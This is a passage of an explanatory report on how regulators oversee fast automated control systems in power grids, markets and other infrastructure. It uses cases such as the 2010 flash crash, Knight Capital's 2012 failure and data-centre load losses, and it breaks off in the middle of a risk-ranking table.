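# Regulatory oversight of real-time automated decision systems in critical infrastructure

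## Automated control of infrastructure and the regulators who oversee it

A real-time automated decision system is software that chooses and carries out operating actions within seconds or minutes, without a person approving each one. Such systems do much of the routine work of critical infrastructure, which includes the electricity, water, transport and communications networks and the financial markets whose failure would seriously harm society. Automatic control predates software. Steam engines in the eighteenth century had mechanical governors to regulate their speed, and power stations have used much the same method ever since. Over the past few decades, operators have handed more kinds of decision to computers. Some of that software now uses machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules.

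Regulators oversee automated control systems mostly through the companies that run them. They set licence conditions and technical standards, then check compliance at fixed intervals through audits, reports and licence reviews. How well this periodic review suits a system depends on how fast the system acts, what sort of software it runs and who is responsible for it. Electricity is a useful first example because a single grid involves automatic decisions at almost every speed.

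### Control timescales in an electricity grid

Generation on a power grid has to match consumption from moment to moment. A mismatch immediately changes the frequency of the alternating current, which operators hold close to 50 hertz in Europe and 60 hertz in North America. The frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption.

Protection relays make the fastest decisions, in milliseconds. A relay measures current and voltage on a line or a transformer. When the readings match the pattern of a fault, such as a line touching a tree, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open. On a high-voltage network, this usually takes around a tenth of a second from start to finish. That is too fast for a person to intervene, so engineers make their decisions months or years earlier, when they choose which readings count as a fault, how long the relay waits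 and which breaker opens first.

Frequency control works in seconds. Governors on generators and controllers on batteries measure the local frequency and change output automatically, the quickest batteries within about a second. Many operators also use automatic generation control, in which a central computer calculates the remaining imbalance and sends new targets to selected plants every few seconds. People decide how much of this capacity to buy. In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) buys these services separately from energy, partly through day-ahead auctions (Woodhouse, 2026, *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing*).

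Countries differ most in dispatch, the choice of which plants should produce more or less over the coming minutes. About every five minutes, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs an optimisation program to find the cheapest combination of output that keeps power flows within safe limits. It then sends instructions to the plants. Staff watch and can step in, but they do not approve each instruction.

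Britain leaves far more to people. Owners decide whether their plants will run, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) then adjusts those plans through the Balancing Mechanism, a market that operates from "gate closure", an hour before delivery, up to real time. Much of this adjustment is needed because the lines between Scotland and England are congested. According to Woodhouse, NESO pays generators behind the bottleneck to stop and others in front of it to start, and takes most of these actions close to real time. Control-room engineers choose the actions with the help of software.

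Planning covers everything from the next day to the next decade, and much of it is manual. NESO's energy team schedules generating units from a day ahead to four hours ahead, using a 47-step process that NESO's *Volta* project page calls heavily manual. Its forecasters prepare demand forecasts in half-hour blocks, and staff update them by hand during the day (NESO, 2025). Further out, people use computer-run studies to decide when a line can close for maintenance and where to build a new one.

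Other infrastructure divides the work between automated systems and people in a similar way. In financial markets, trading programs place and cancel orders in less than a thousandth of a second, while people choose the strategies and the loss limits. Exchanges also set automatic halts in advance. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops US share trading for 15 minutes. On railways, interlocking equipment prevents a signaller from setting two conflicting routes, and train protection applies the brakes if a driver goes too fast, but a signaller still decides which late train goes first. In water supply, staff choose the tank levels and chlorine doses, while controllers start pumps when a tank falls to the set level and adjust dosing from sensor readings. Water quality problems often take hours to spread, which leaves time to notice a mistake, but operating a valve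 at the wrong moment can burst a pipe in seconds.

### Rules, optimisers and trained models

Speed settles when a person can decide. The method inside the software settles what a regulator can check, and three methods matter here.

A fixed-rule system follows rules its engineers wrote, such as "discharge the battery at half power if frequency falls below 49.8 hertz". A regulator can read the rule, ask why the threshold is 49.8 and test the equipment against it. In *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, accepts that established testing and good software engineering can give suitable assurance for rule-based software. Assurance means evidence and independent checking that a system does what its owner claims. The document refers readers to IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

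With optimisation software, engineers specify a goal and constraints, and a solver searches for the best answer. Because nobody writes the answer itself, and a small change in the inputs can alter it greatly, the regulator has to examine the goal, the constraints and what happens when the solver finds no solution. Input data deserve at least as much attention. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) traces most pricing anomalies in the Texas market to wrong data entering the dispatch optimiser. ERCOT's rule-based check for these anomalies was slow, and some could go undetected for more than six months.

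Reading the code of a machine learning system such as a neural network reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on numbers set during training. A regulator needs to know what the training data covered, how the model performs in conditions outside that data, and whether a retrained model counts as a new system. Performance can also fall while the software stays the same, because live conditions move away from those in the developers' data, a problem engineers call drift.

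Ofgem says that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", whereas non-AI systems may be. The possible reasons it gives are AI's dependence on training data, the complexity of the task, and a very large, unstructured range of possible inputs. The claim is strongly worded but broadly right in practice. A developer can test a neural network on a million grid conditions and still not know what it will do in the next one, and no engineer can point to the line of code that produced a given output.

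However, the sentence is too broad as a statement about all AI. Ofgem defines AI as computer systems that perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence, which includes some very simple models. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of if-then questions, is a machine learning method that ERCOT describes as easy to understand and interpret; an engineer can print a small one and check every branch. The Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, built a model that recommends how much reserve power NESO should hold, and it says in *National Energy System Operator* that operators can see exactly why the model recommends a particular amount. Many trained models are also predictable in the everyday sense that they give the same output each time for the same input once training has ended, although it remains unknown which inputs will produce a bad output.

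The sentence also overstates how thoroughly conventional software can be tested. A fixed-rule system with 100 on/off inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Engineers can instead reason about the structure of the rules, but they sometimes miss faults. A flaw in ordinary alarm software left operators in Ohio unaware of failing lines before the North American blackout of August 2003. The useful questions for a regulator are therefore how many inputs a system takes, how far anyone can reason about the untested cases, and what protection surrounds the system. Ofgem's position on protection is better founded. Because the reliability of an AI component is hard to determine, Ofgem expects much of the overall reliability to come from the equipment and people around it.

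### What control rooms use now

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in control rooms. Britain's clearest success is in solar power, where the start-up Open Climate Fix combined weather forecasts, satellite images and live generation readings to predict output. According to an independent review for the British government, reported in Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), this halved NESO's solar forecasting errors and saves £30 million a year in reserve costs.

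ERCOT, which serves more than 27 million customers, has built one tool to predict how much charge the batteries on its grid hold, individually and in total, and another to predict the demand of large flexible users of power. Both tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead by averaging the results of seven machine learning models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Staff read the forecasts in a web-based analysis tool. ERCOT was also developing a machine learning tool to find pricing anomalies faster. It listed real-time advice to operators and quicker network calculations only as potential uses, and it warned that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are probabilistic, which limits their reliability in critical applications.

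NESO has a more ambitious plan, the Volta programme, to rebuild scheduling and dispatch around machine learning and new optimisers. Ahmadi, who manages the programme, describes the design in *Volta programme*. Trained models first estimate demand, renewable output and the state of the network. An optimiser then plans over horizons from 15 minutes to two hours, a second works out instructions for the present moment, and a display shows the operator the results. Ahmadi lists "enhanced or automated operator decision support" among the programme's aims, so it remains open how much a person will eventually decide.

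So far Volta has consisted of designs and prototypes:

- The Advanced Scheduling Adviser, a £1 million project, set out to recommend and test schedules in place of some of the 47 manual steps. NESO planned a development roadmap and a proof of concept.
- The Real Time Predictor, at £1.6 million, forecasts demand for the control room. NESO's *Volta* page on this project values a 50 MW cut in forecasting error at about £43 million a year, which is 50 MW multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year and by £100 per megawatt-hour.
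- The Grand Optimiser defines how the various optimisers should work together. The outputs that NESO's *The Volta programme* lists are an overall design, an architecture plan, a roadmap and a mock-up of the interface.

In a roadmap that Ahmadi dates to the third quarter of 2025, the next step for the adviser and the predictor was shadow running in the control room, planned for the second half of 2026. During shadow running, the software works on live data, and staff record its outputs but do not act on them.

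Developers are also offering tools that help operators cope with alarms, which can arrive in the hundreds when something breaks. A tool from EPRI (2026), the American utilities' research institute, sorts alarms by urgency and answers questions in plain English. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows a similar dashboard from a US national laboratory, and neither tool operates switches.

Machine learning in these two operators' control rooms gives advice, and the action still comes from fixed rules, conventional optimisers and people. In *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Lucy Yu, the British government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, found the same across the sector (Yu, 2026). She lists grid control among current uses of AI but describes autonomous grid operation, along with probabilistic and more decentralised management, as "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today".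 Trained models are closer to direct action at the edges of the grid. Ofgem's examples of AI in physical control include automation that runs battery storage in line with forecasts of generation and demand.

The distinction between advice and action is also less clear than it seems. ERCOT's battery forecast appears on a screen, where a person can question it. NESO intends its demand predictor to feed the core optimiser, so a forecasting error could change the instructions to power stations even if nobody reads the forecast. A regulator who asks only whether a model "controls" anything would miss this indirect effect.

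### Who does what

Responsibility for such a system falls on several bodies, and the division varies by country.

| Role | Great Britain | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: balances the grid and answers for the tools it uses | NESO | ERCOT |
| Economic regulator: oversees costs, performance and market rules | Ofgem | Public Utility Commission of Texas |
| Reliability or safety body | Ofgem enforces network security standards through licences; the Health and Safety Executive deals with physical danger | The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards; a regional body checks compliance |
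| Cyber authority | Ofgem and the energy ministry regulate jointly; the National Cyber Security Centre advises | NERC's cyber standards bind the operator; a federal agency, CISA, advises |
| Supplier: builds the software and supports it | On Volta, firms such as Tapestry, IBM and Faculty AI | Software vendors under contract to ERCOT |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission certified NERC as the US electric reliability organisation in 2006 under the Federal Power Act. NERC's rules already affect how operators can use machine learning. ERCOT notes that NERC's cyber standards limit its use of cloud computing, where other industries do much of their model training, and that some definitions may need to change before it can make more use of the cloud.

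Suppliers know most about how a model works, but they are the hardest party for a regulator to reach. They often hold no licence, so the regulator has to question them through the operator. Ofgem holds organisations accountable for the consequences of the AI they use and expects their governance to cover the supply chain.

### The cycle of periodic review

Ofgem reviews NESO's performance periodically. It set a price control for 2021 to 2026 that fixed the terms on which the operator could recover its costs, and divided those years into two-year business plan periods and a final one-year period. Ofgem's *Performance Panel's end-scheme assessment of NESO's performance for BP3* (2026) covers the final period, from April 2025 to March 2026. When that year ended, NESO reported on its performance objectives, its value for money and the views of its stakeholders, and a panel and Ofgem each assessed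 its performance.

Both assessments appeared on 2 September 2026, seventeen months after the period began, and judged the year as a whole. Ofgem examines particular incidents separately. Its *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (2026), for example, excludes NESO's handling of events during the extreme heat of June 2026, which Ofgem is investigating. Oversight in the United States is also periodic, with audits of the main grid operators under NERC's system at least once every three years.

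The British cycle is becoming less rigid. Ofgem's new framework for NESO allows the operator's performance to be challenged continually as well as at fixed points, and the two organisations meet monthly and quarterly. Energy UK's *Response to Ofgem's consultation on the implementation of NESO's enduring regulatory framework* (2026) welcomes the change but asks for clearer criteria and for the industry to see what is discussed and agreed at the meetings. Energy UK is the trade body for energy companies, which have an interest in that access.

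### An invented battery controller

To illustrate the scale of the regulator's task, suppose a controller manages a group of batteries with a combined power of 400 MW. Every 4 seconds it reads the grid frequency and the charge left in each battery, calculates how much the batteries should charge or discharge, and sends them a new instruction without human approval. The calculation could use a fixed rule, an optimiser or a trained model. The 4-second interval is realistic, since automatic generation control commonly works on a cycle of two to six seconds.

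The controller makes a decision every 4 seconds, which adds up to 21,600 a day, or about 7.9 million a year. Each decision involves little energy, since the batteries deliver about 0.44 megawatt-hours in 4 seconds at full power. But the batteries can also swing from charging at 400 MW to discharging at 400 MW, a change of 800 MW, which is roughly 2% of average demand in Great Britain.

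## Why decisions made in seconds need more than periodic review

Suppose a fault makes the invented battery controller send wrong instructions. An engineer in the control room takes 30 seconds to notice a problem, 60 seconds to trace it to the batteries, and 30 seconds to switch them to manual control. That is quick for a person, but the controller sends 30 more instructions in those 120 seconds.

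### Intervention time and time to harm

Those 120 seconds are the intervention time, which is the time needed to notice a wrong action, understand it, decide what to do and stop or correct it. The time to harm is the time between the wrong action and damage that nobody can readily undo. Oversight can correct a decision only if the intervention time is shorter than the time to harm. Periodic review has an intervention time of months or more, so it can prevent harm that builds up slowly, but after a fast failure it can only improve later decisions.

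Whether 120 seconds is short enough depends on the state of the grid. On a calm afternoon, it gives the engineer plenty of time. Suppose the batteries charge at 400 MW when they should be idle. In 120 seconds they take about 13 megawatt-hours from the grid, and other plants produce a little more. At £100 per megawatt-hour, the mistake costs about £1,300.

Now suppose that a large power station has just failed, frequency is down to 49.5 hertz, and every other reserve is already at full output. The batteries are discharging at 400 MW when the fault makes the controller charge them at 400 MW instead, so the grid loses 800 MW. Frequency then falls at a rate of

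50 × P ÷ (2 × E) hertz per second,

where P is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. With P at 0.8 gigawatts and E at 120 gigawatt-seconds, a plausible low figure for Great Britain, frequency falls by about 0.17 hertz every second. In about 4 seconds it reaches 48.8 hertz, where British relays start to disconnect customers. Electric motors use less power as frequency drops, which might add a few seconds, but the engineer needs 120. The same fault in the same controller can therefore have a time to harm of hours or of seconds, and a regulator has to plan for the worst conditions that could realistically occur.

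The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactors in the United States, applies this comparison formally. Its guidance for reviewers, NRC (2016), covers safety actions that a plant's owner wants people to perform. The owner must show that operators have more time than they need, and must estimate the time needed from steps such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking a valve. The owner must also add a margin, and one method the NRC accepts is to make it as long as the slowest recovery from any single credible mistake. If the battery engineer could lose 60 seconds by first blaming the wrong plant, that method would require 180 seconds instead of 120. NRC staff look more closely when the margin is under 30 minutes, and an owner whose operators cannot act in time should consider automation. A nuclear industry standard in the GlobalSpec catalogue also gives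 criteria for choosing between manual and automatic action.

Real interventions can take longer than the steps suggest. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, whether an intervention can succeed depends partly on the overseer's authority, skill and willingness to act, and on the intervention's cost. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) says people tend to let a process run rather than use an emergency stop, because stopping and restarting it is expensive and slow. The battery engineer might well wait another minute before giving up 400 MW of useful reserve on a suspicion.

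When people cannot intervene in time, they can test the controller beforehand and limit what it may do, or they can build the intervention into the system, for example with a separate device that disconnects the batteries if they charge while frequency is falling. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends a similar approach for software security, where some attacks also move too fast for a person to approve each response. An accountable person defines in advance an "action envelope" containing only actions that the organisation can reverse soon enough. Any other action waits for approval or is unavailable to the machine.

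*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, sets a stricter condition. It accepts more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. Taken literally, this would rule out an ordinary protection relay, because nobody can interrupt one within a tenth of a second. The paper's table of oversight modes is more practical. It allows full automation within predefined safety constraints and with a fallback, a simpler control method that takes over when the main one fails.

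### Repetition, change and interaction

Speed is the main reason periodic review falls short, but another is that software with a faulty rule goes wrong every time the same conditions return, whereas a person who misreads a gauge may do so only once. If one in 10,000 of the battery controller's 7.9 million decisions a year is wrong, that is about 790 wrong decisions a year, or two a day. An auditor who checks 1,000 decisions at random has only a 10% chance of finding a wrong one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and would have to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A computer can check the entire log, but only for faults that somebody has thought to describe.

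Software also changes between reviews. If a company retrains a model every month and the regulator examines it once a year, eleven of the twelve versions go into use unexamined. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate as conditions drift from those in its training data. A model trained to forecast electricity demand before many homes had solar panels will predict too much demand on sunny afternoons, and the error will grow as more homes install them. The average error for the year might still look acceptable, because the forecasts for nights and cloudy days remain good.

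The hardest problem for a regulator is that systems from different companies can each pass review and still fail together, because each responds to conditions that the others create. American data centres are a recent example, involving conventional equipment and no machine learning. A data centre switches to backup power when the grid voltage dips, to protect its computers. A fault on a transmission line causes a brief dip over a wide area, so dozens of data centres can disconnect from the grid at the same moment.

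NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared on 10 July 2024. After a fault on a 230-kilovolt line, automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, because most such faults are temporary. This one was permanent, so each attempt made the voltage dip again, and it dipped six times in 82 seconds. Some data centres have backup systems that count dips and, after three within a minute, keep the centre off the grid until a person reconnects it. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they turned a fault on one line into a large and lasting loss of demand.

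Data centres disconnected again in February 2025, and on a much larger scale on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the third loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has experienced. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes; the NERC standard allows 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, the chairman of PJM's operating committee, said that the line's protection had cleared the fault normally and that the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

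An inspector at any one of these data centres would probably have found nothing wrong, since the backup power worked and the computers kept running. POWER Magazine notes that the effects on the grid do not appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log. Detecting them requires looking at the grid as a whole, and writing rules then takes time. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM sent proposals to the federal energy regulator in November 2026, 28 months after the first event.

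### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have dealt with high-speed interaction for longer. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. Their staffs' joint findings, available on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, centre on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

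| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 p.m. | High-frequency traders, who have bought some of these contracts, begin selling them too, and the price starts to fall steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m. | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
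| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to recover |
| About 2:51 p.m. | The selling program finishes |
| 3:00 p.m. | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The selling program always aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how little time had passed. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another. If 100,000 contracts traded in a minute, the program would try to sell 9,000. If the traders doubled that volume among themselves, it would try to sell 18,000, although no new buyer had arrived. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the fund group, which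 involved some manual trading and took price into account, had lasted more than five hours.

The E-mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before the pause. The automatic halt for the whole stock market did not operate because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The five-second pause came from a different mechanism, which the Chicago exchange had installed to interrupt a chain of falling prices in its own contracts. The fall ended when trading resumed, which strongly suggests that the pause worked, although a single event cannot show how the price would have moved without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee to the two regulators also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds could be too short if major news were driving the market.

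The pause did not cover individual shares. When share prices swung, many firms' systems automatically paused trading so that staff could check the data. This was sensible for each firm, but it left few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their values moments earlier, some for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, a remedy that grid operators do not have after a blackout.

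People still disagree about what caused the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, which uses audit-trail data on E-mini trading, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause it and that they traded as they had on the three days before. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, and American prosecutors linked his trading to the crash. The finding about high-frequency traders is more troubling for a regulator, because if their programs behaved normally, a review of any one of them on 5 May would have given no warning.

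Much smaller events of this kind are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) counts 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in the prices of individual American shares between 2006 and 2011, more than a dozen per trading day, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compares such events across several years and finds that a shortage of willing buyers and sellers played the dominant role, as it did in the flash crash. Nobody can step in during an event that lasts a second. Investigators needed almost five months to explain the flash crash, most of which happened in five minutes.

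### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's failure involved one company, and people had much longer to react. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that this function used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

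On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on its eight servers to replace the old function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. At about 8:01 on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automated emails about an error, and they sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

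When trading opened, the eighth server started the old function. With no working counter, it kept sending orders after it had completed the customers' requests. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. Knight lost more than $460 million.

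Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they were slow to understand why. The account that held the unwanted shares also held positions from other sources, the monitoring screen did not show the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to repair the program while it was running, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started the old function too. Knight's experience suggests that 60 seconds is an optimistic estimate for the battery engineer's diagnosis.

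An automatic stop could have prevented most of the damage. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they had built up in that account at a steady rate over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

Knight had also been through periodic review. Since July 2011, an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, to review those controls at least once a year, and to have their chief executive certify them. Knight's staff reviewed the controls and concluded that the firm complied, and the chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012. No reviewer in March could have examined code installed in late July, but a careful one could have seen that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the program with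 those entering it, that its limits did not block any orders, and that no second person checked new installations. The SEC found that a simple written requirement for that last check could have prevented the event. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Neither the flash crash nor the Knight failure involved modern machine learning. The fund group's program and Knight's old function followed fixed rules, and investigators could trace what each had done. The comparison between how fast a system acts and how fast people can respond still applies to a trained model, because it doesn't depend on the software's method. The lessons of the unread warnings and the unconnected limit also apply, because those were failures of management. Diagnosing a failure would probably take longer with a neural network, because it has no faulty line of code for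 engineers to find.

### The case against separate oversight

Infrastructure has relied on fast automation for decades under ordinary engineering standards, mostly with good results. Replacing it with people would often make matters worse. The NRC's *Item B-17*, a 1982 study of whether to automate more reactor safety actions, assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 uses and that trained operators under high stress fail about once in 100. NRC staff called the uncertainties in these assumptions very large, but it is plausible that operators fail more often. The NRC eventually closed the question without new requirements, because better training, emergency procedures and plant-by-plant safety studies had dealt with the concern.

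Evidence from markets gives the same objection some support. A staff study reported in CFTC (2018) examined 2.2 billion transactions in 16 heavily traded futures contracts from 2012 to 2017, a period of extensive automated trading. It found that sharp price movements did not become consistently more frequent or more intense. This is good evidence against the idea that fast trading makes markets steadily more dangerous, but weaker evidence that fast trading needs no special controls, because regulators and exchanges had started adding such controls after the flash crash, before the study period began.

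Ordinary standards for protection relays already include many of the safeguards proposed for fast automated decisions. Engineers test the relay before they install it, its settings restrict what it can do, and a second relay acts if the first one fails. The engineering record shows that this approach works for devices with a few inputs and settings that seldom change, but it provides little evidence about whether the approach would work for a model with hundreds of inputs and a new version every month.

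Another objection is that regulators should worry more about slow decisions, because under-investment, poor maintenance and weak preparation for bad weather may do more harm than any control program. In February 2021, cold weather disabled power stations and gas supplies across Texas, where many owners had not prepared their equipment for it. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, and the state counted 246 deaths. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that better preparation and power transfers between regions helped the United States avoid planned blackouts during the bitter cold of early 2026.

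This objection is right about priorities. A regulator with a small technical staff should not move its best engineers from winter preparation to a battery controller that can do little damage. But the objection gives no reason to think that annual reviews would catch a fast failure. One risk can also worsen the other, because a grid short of spare capacity leaves less time to correct a control error.

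Automatic stops can protect their owners while making conditions worse for everyone else. The data centres' backup systems did this, as did the trading systems that withdrew from the market in 2010. Automatic disconnections also helped to spread the British blackout of August 2019 and the Iberian blackout of April 2025. If every battery owner in a region installed a device that disconnects at 49.5 hertz, the grid would lose those batteries when it needed them. A regulator who requires automatic stops therefore has to consider what happens when many of them operate at once.

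These objections are reasons not to create a separate regulator or rulebook for all fast-acting systems. Systems whose time to harm is shorter than the intervention time still need extra requirements, which can usually go in existing licences and technical standards.

### The place of periodic review

Periodic review is still useful under such an arrangement, because most of the weaknesses at Knight were present long before 1 August 2012. A reviewer with months to work can check whether limits actually block anything, who receives the warnings, whether the company tests each new version and whether anyone has authority to disconnect a faulty system. Reviewers can also compare incidents over several years, which staff dealing with a live failure have no time to do. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that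 fault without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, a question an outside reviewer could have raised.

A periodic review cannot stop a failure in progress or show that a version installed later is safe, and a review of one company will seldom reveal how its systems interact with those of other companies. A useful annual review of the battery controller would therefore begin with three figures: the shortest credible time to harm, the time staff took to intervene in a realistic drill, and the time the automatic stop took in its last test. If harm could occur in 4 seconds and staff took 120 to intervene, the operator's safety case depends on the tested stop time and on the limits it set before switching the controller on.

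## Deciding which systems to supervise and under what legal duties

A regulator can ask for those three figures only if it knows that the controller exists. Licences usually name companies and power stations but seldom the software that runs them. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, told Ofgem that some energy firms keep a register of their AI systems, while others still do not know where they use AI. Part of the problem is "shadow AI", tools that staff adopt without approval. Governments also have trouble keeping track of their own software. According to City & State (2026), New York City still lacks a complete inventory of its AI tools, three years after the state comptroller criticised its agencies' patchy approach.

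### Compiling an inventory

If a regulator asks companies to list their "AI", they may leave out a fixed-rule controller that could black out a city, and they may disagree about whether an optimiser counts. It is safer to ask which software can change the state of equipment or place a market order without a person's approval, and which other software supplies its inputs. The second question would identify, for example, demand forecasting software that feeds a dispatch program.

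Each system then needs an entry with enough detail to rank it. If the invented battery controller used a neural network from an outside supplier, its entry might look like this:

| Inventory field | Entry for the battery controller |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | Operations director of the battery company |
| Supplier and version | Outside software firm, version installed on 3 November |
| Method | Neural network, retrained every month |
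| Inputs | Grid frequency and the charge in each battery |
| Actions without approval | Charge or discharge at up to 400 MW, every 4 seconds |
| Shortest credible time to harm | About 4 seconds |
| Intervention time in the last drill | 120 seconds |
| Automatic stop | Separate device that disconnects the batteries; date and result of last test |
| Other users of the same software | Two other battery companies |

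The battery company may not be able to fill in the last row, because it sees only its own contract. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy, argued in its response to Ofgem that only the regulator can see the risks of many firms relying on the same models and suppliers. If all three battery companies had 400 MW each, one bad update could swing their combined output by 2,400 MW.

AI inside suppliers' products is the hardest to find. A battery maker might use a trained model to estimate how much charge is left, and the operator might regard the result as an ordinary sensor reading. A routine software update could also replace a formula with a model without anyone at the operator noticing. Most organisations that run critical infrastructure buy AI rather than build it, according to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), which summarises a paper by the technology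 trade body techUK. Buckley therefore treats the purchase as a useful checkpoint. A buyer has the most influence before it signs, when it can still insist that the supplier declare any trained model and give notice before changing one.

Ofgem similarly says in its May 2026 guidance that a company cannot outsource responsibility for safety and should be able to find out from its suppliers what AI a product contains, how it can fail and what controls it needs.

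A regulator should also check operators' answers, for example by comparing them with purchasing records, grid connection agreements and incident reports. Its engineers can also pick a few control actions from an operator's log and trace each one back through every program that contributed to it. Tracing takes time, but it can reveal a model the operator did not know it had.

### New York's audit of utilities

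On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls this an audit, although the first stage is mostly a request for information. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with widely accepted governance frameworks (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). They must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

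The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that some of the utilities' AI work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools carry risks. The order lists several, including invented outputs, bias, cyber attacks, configuration errors and brittleness (a tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions). Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service, whose staff support the commission, described the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure as a new kind of threat.

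The utilities' public replies were cooperative and brief. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early. National Grid said it would provide the inventory and cited its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance.

Public information so far comes mainly from the order and these replies. Utility Dive reports that regulators gave examples such as predicting power cuts and electricity use, analysing drone images of trees near power lines, and a National Grid system that helps free up grid capacity for large new customers. None of these operates equipment within seconds. New York's utilities may have few systems that do, or they may have them but not think of them as AI.

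The order's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, to meet objectives set by people. Including predictions is sensible because forecasts can influence decisions indirectly. But read literally, the definition also covers a thermostat. Because it can be read broadly or narrowly, one utility might list all its automatic controls while another lists only its neural networks, and the commission could not compare the two inventories.

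The order also leaves a gap in coverage because it applies to utilities, whereas the New York Independent System Operator, which dispatches the state's power stations, answers mainly to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Reporting is a separate problem, since a utility that retrains a model monthly will use about six versions between reports. The commission could close that reporting gap by requiring notice whenever a system gains the power to act without approval.

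### A ranking method

No regulator can examine every entry closely, so it needs a way to choose. Six factors cover most of what matters: time to harm, authority to act, reversibility, reach, dependence on other systems, and how often the model changes. The table gives each factor a score from 1 to 3 for three invented cases. The first is a forecast of national electricity demand that staff read on a screen. The second is a tool that recommends which power stations should produce more or less over the next 15 minutes, with an engineer approving each change. The third is the battery controller.

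| Factor | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Forecast | Recommendation | Battery controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm, in the worst credible conditions | More than a day | Less than the intervention time | 2 | 2 | 3 |
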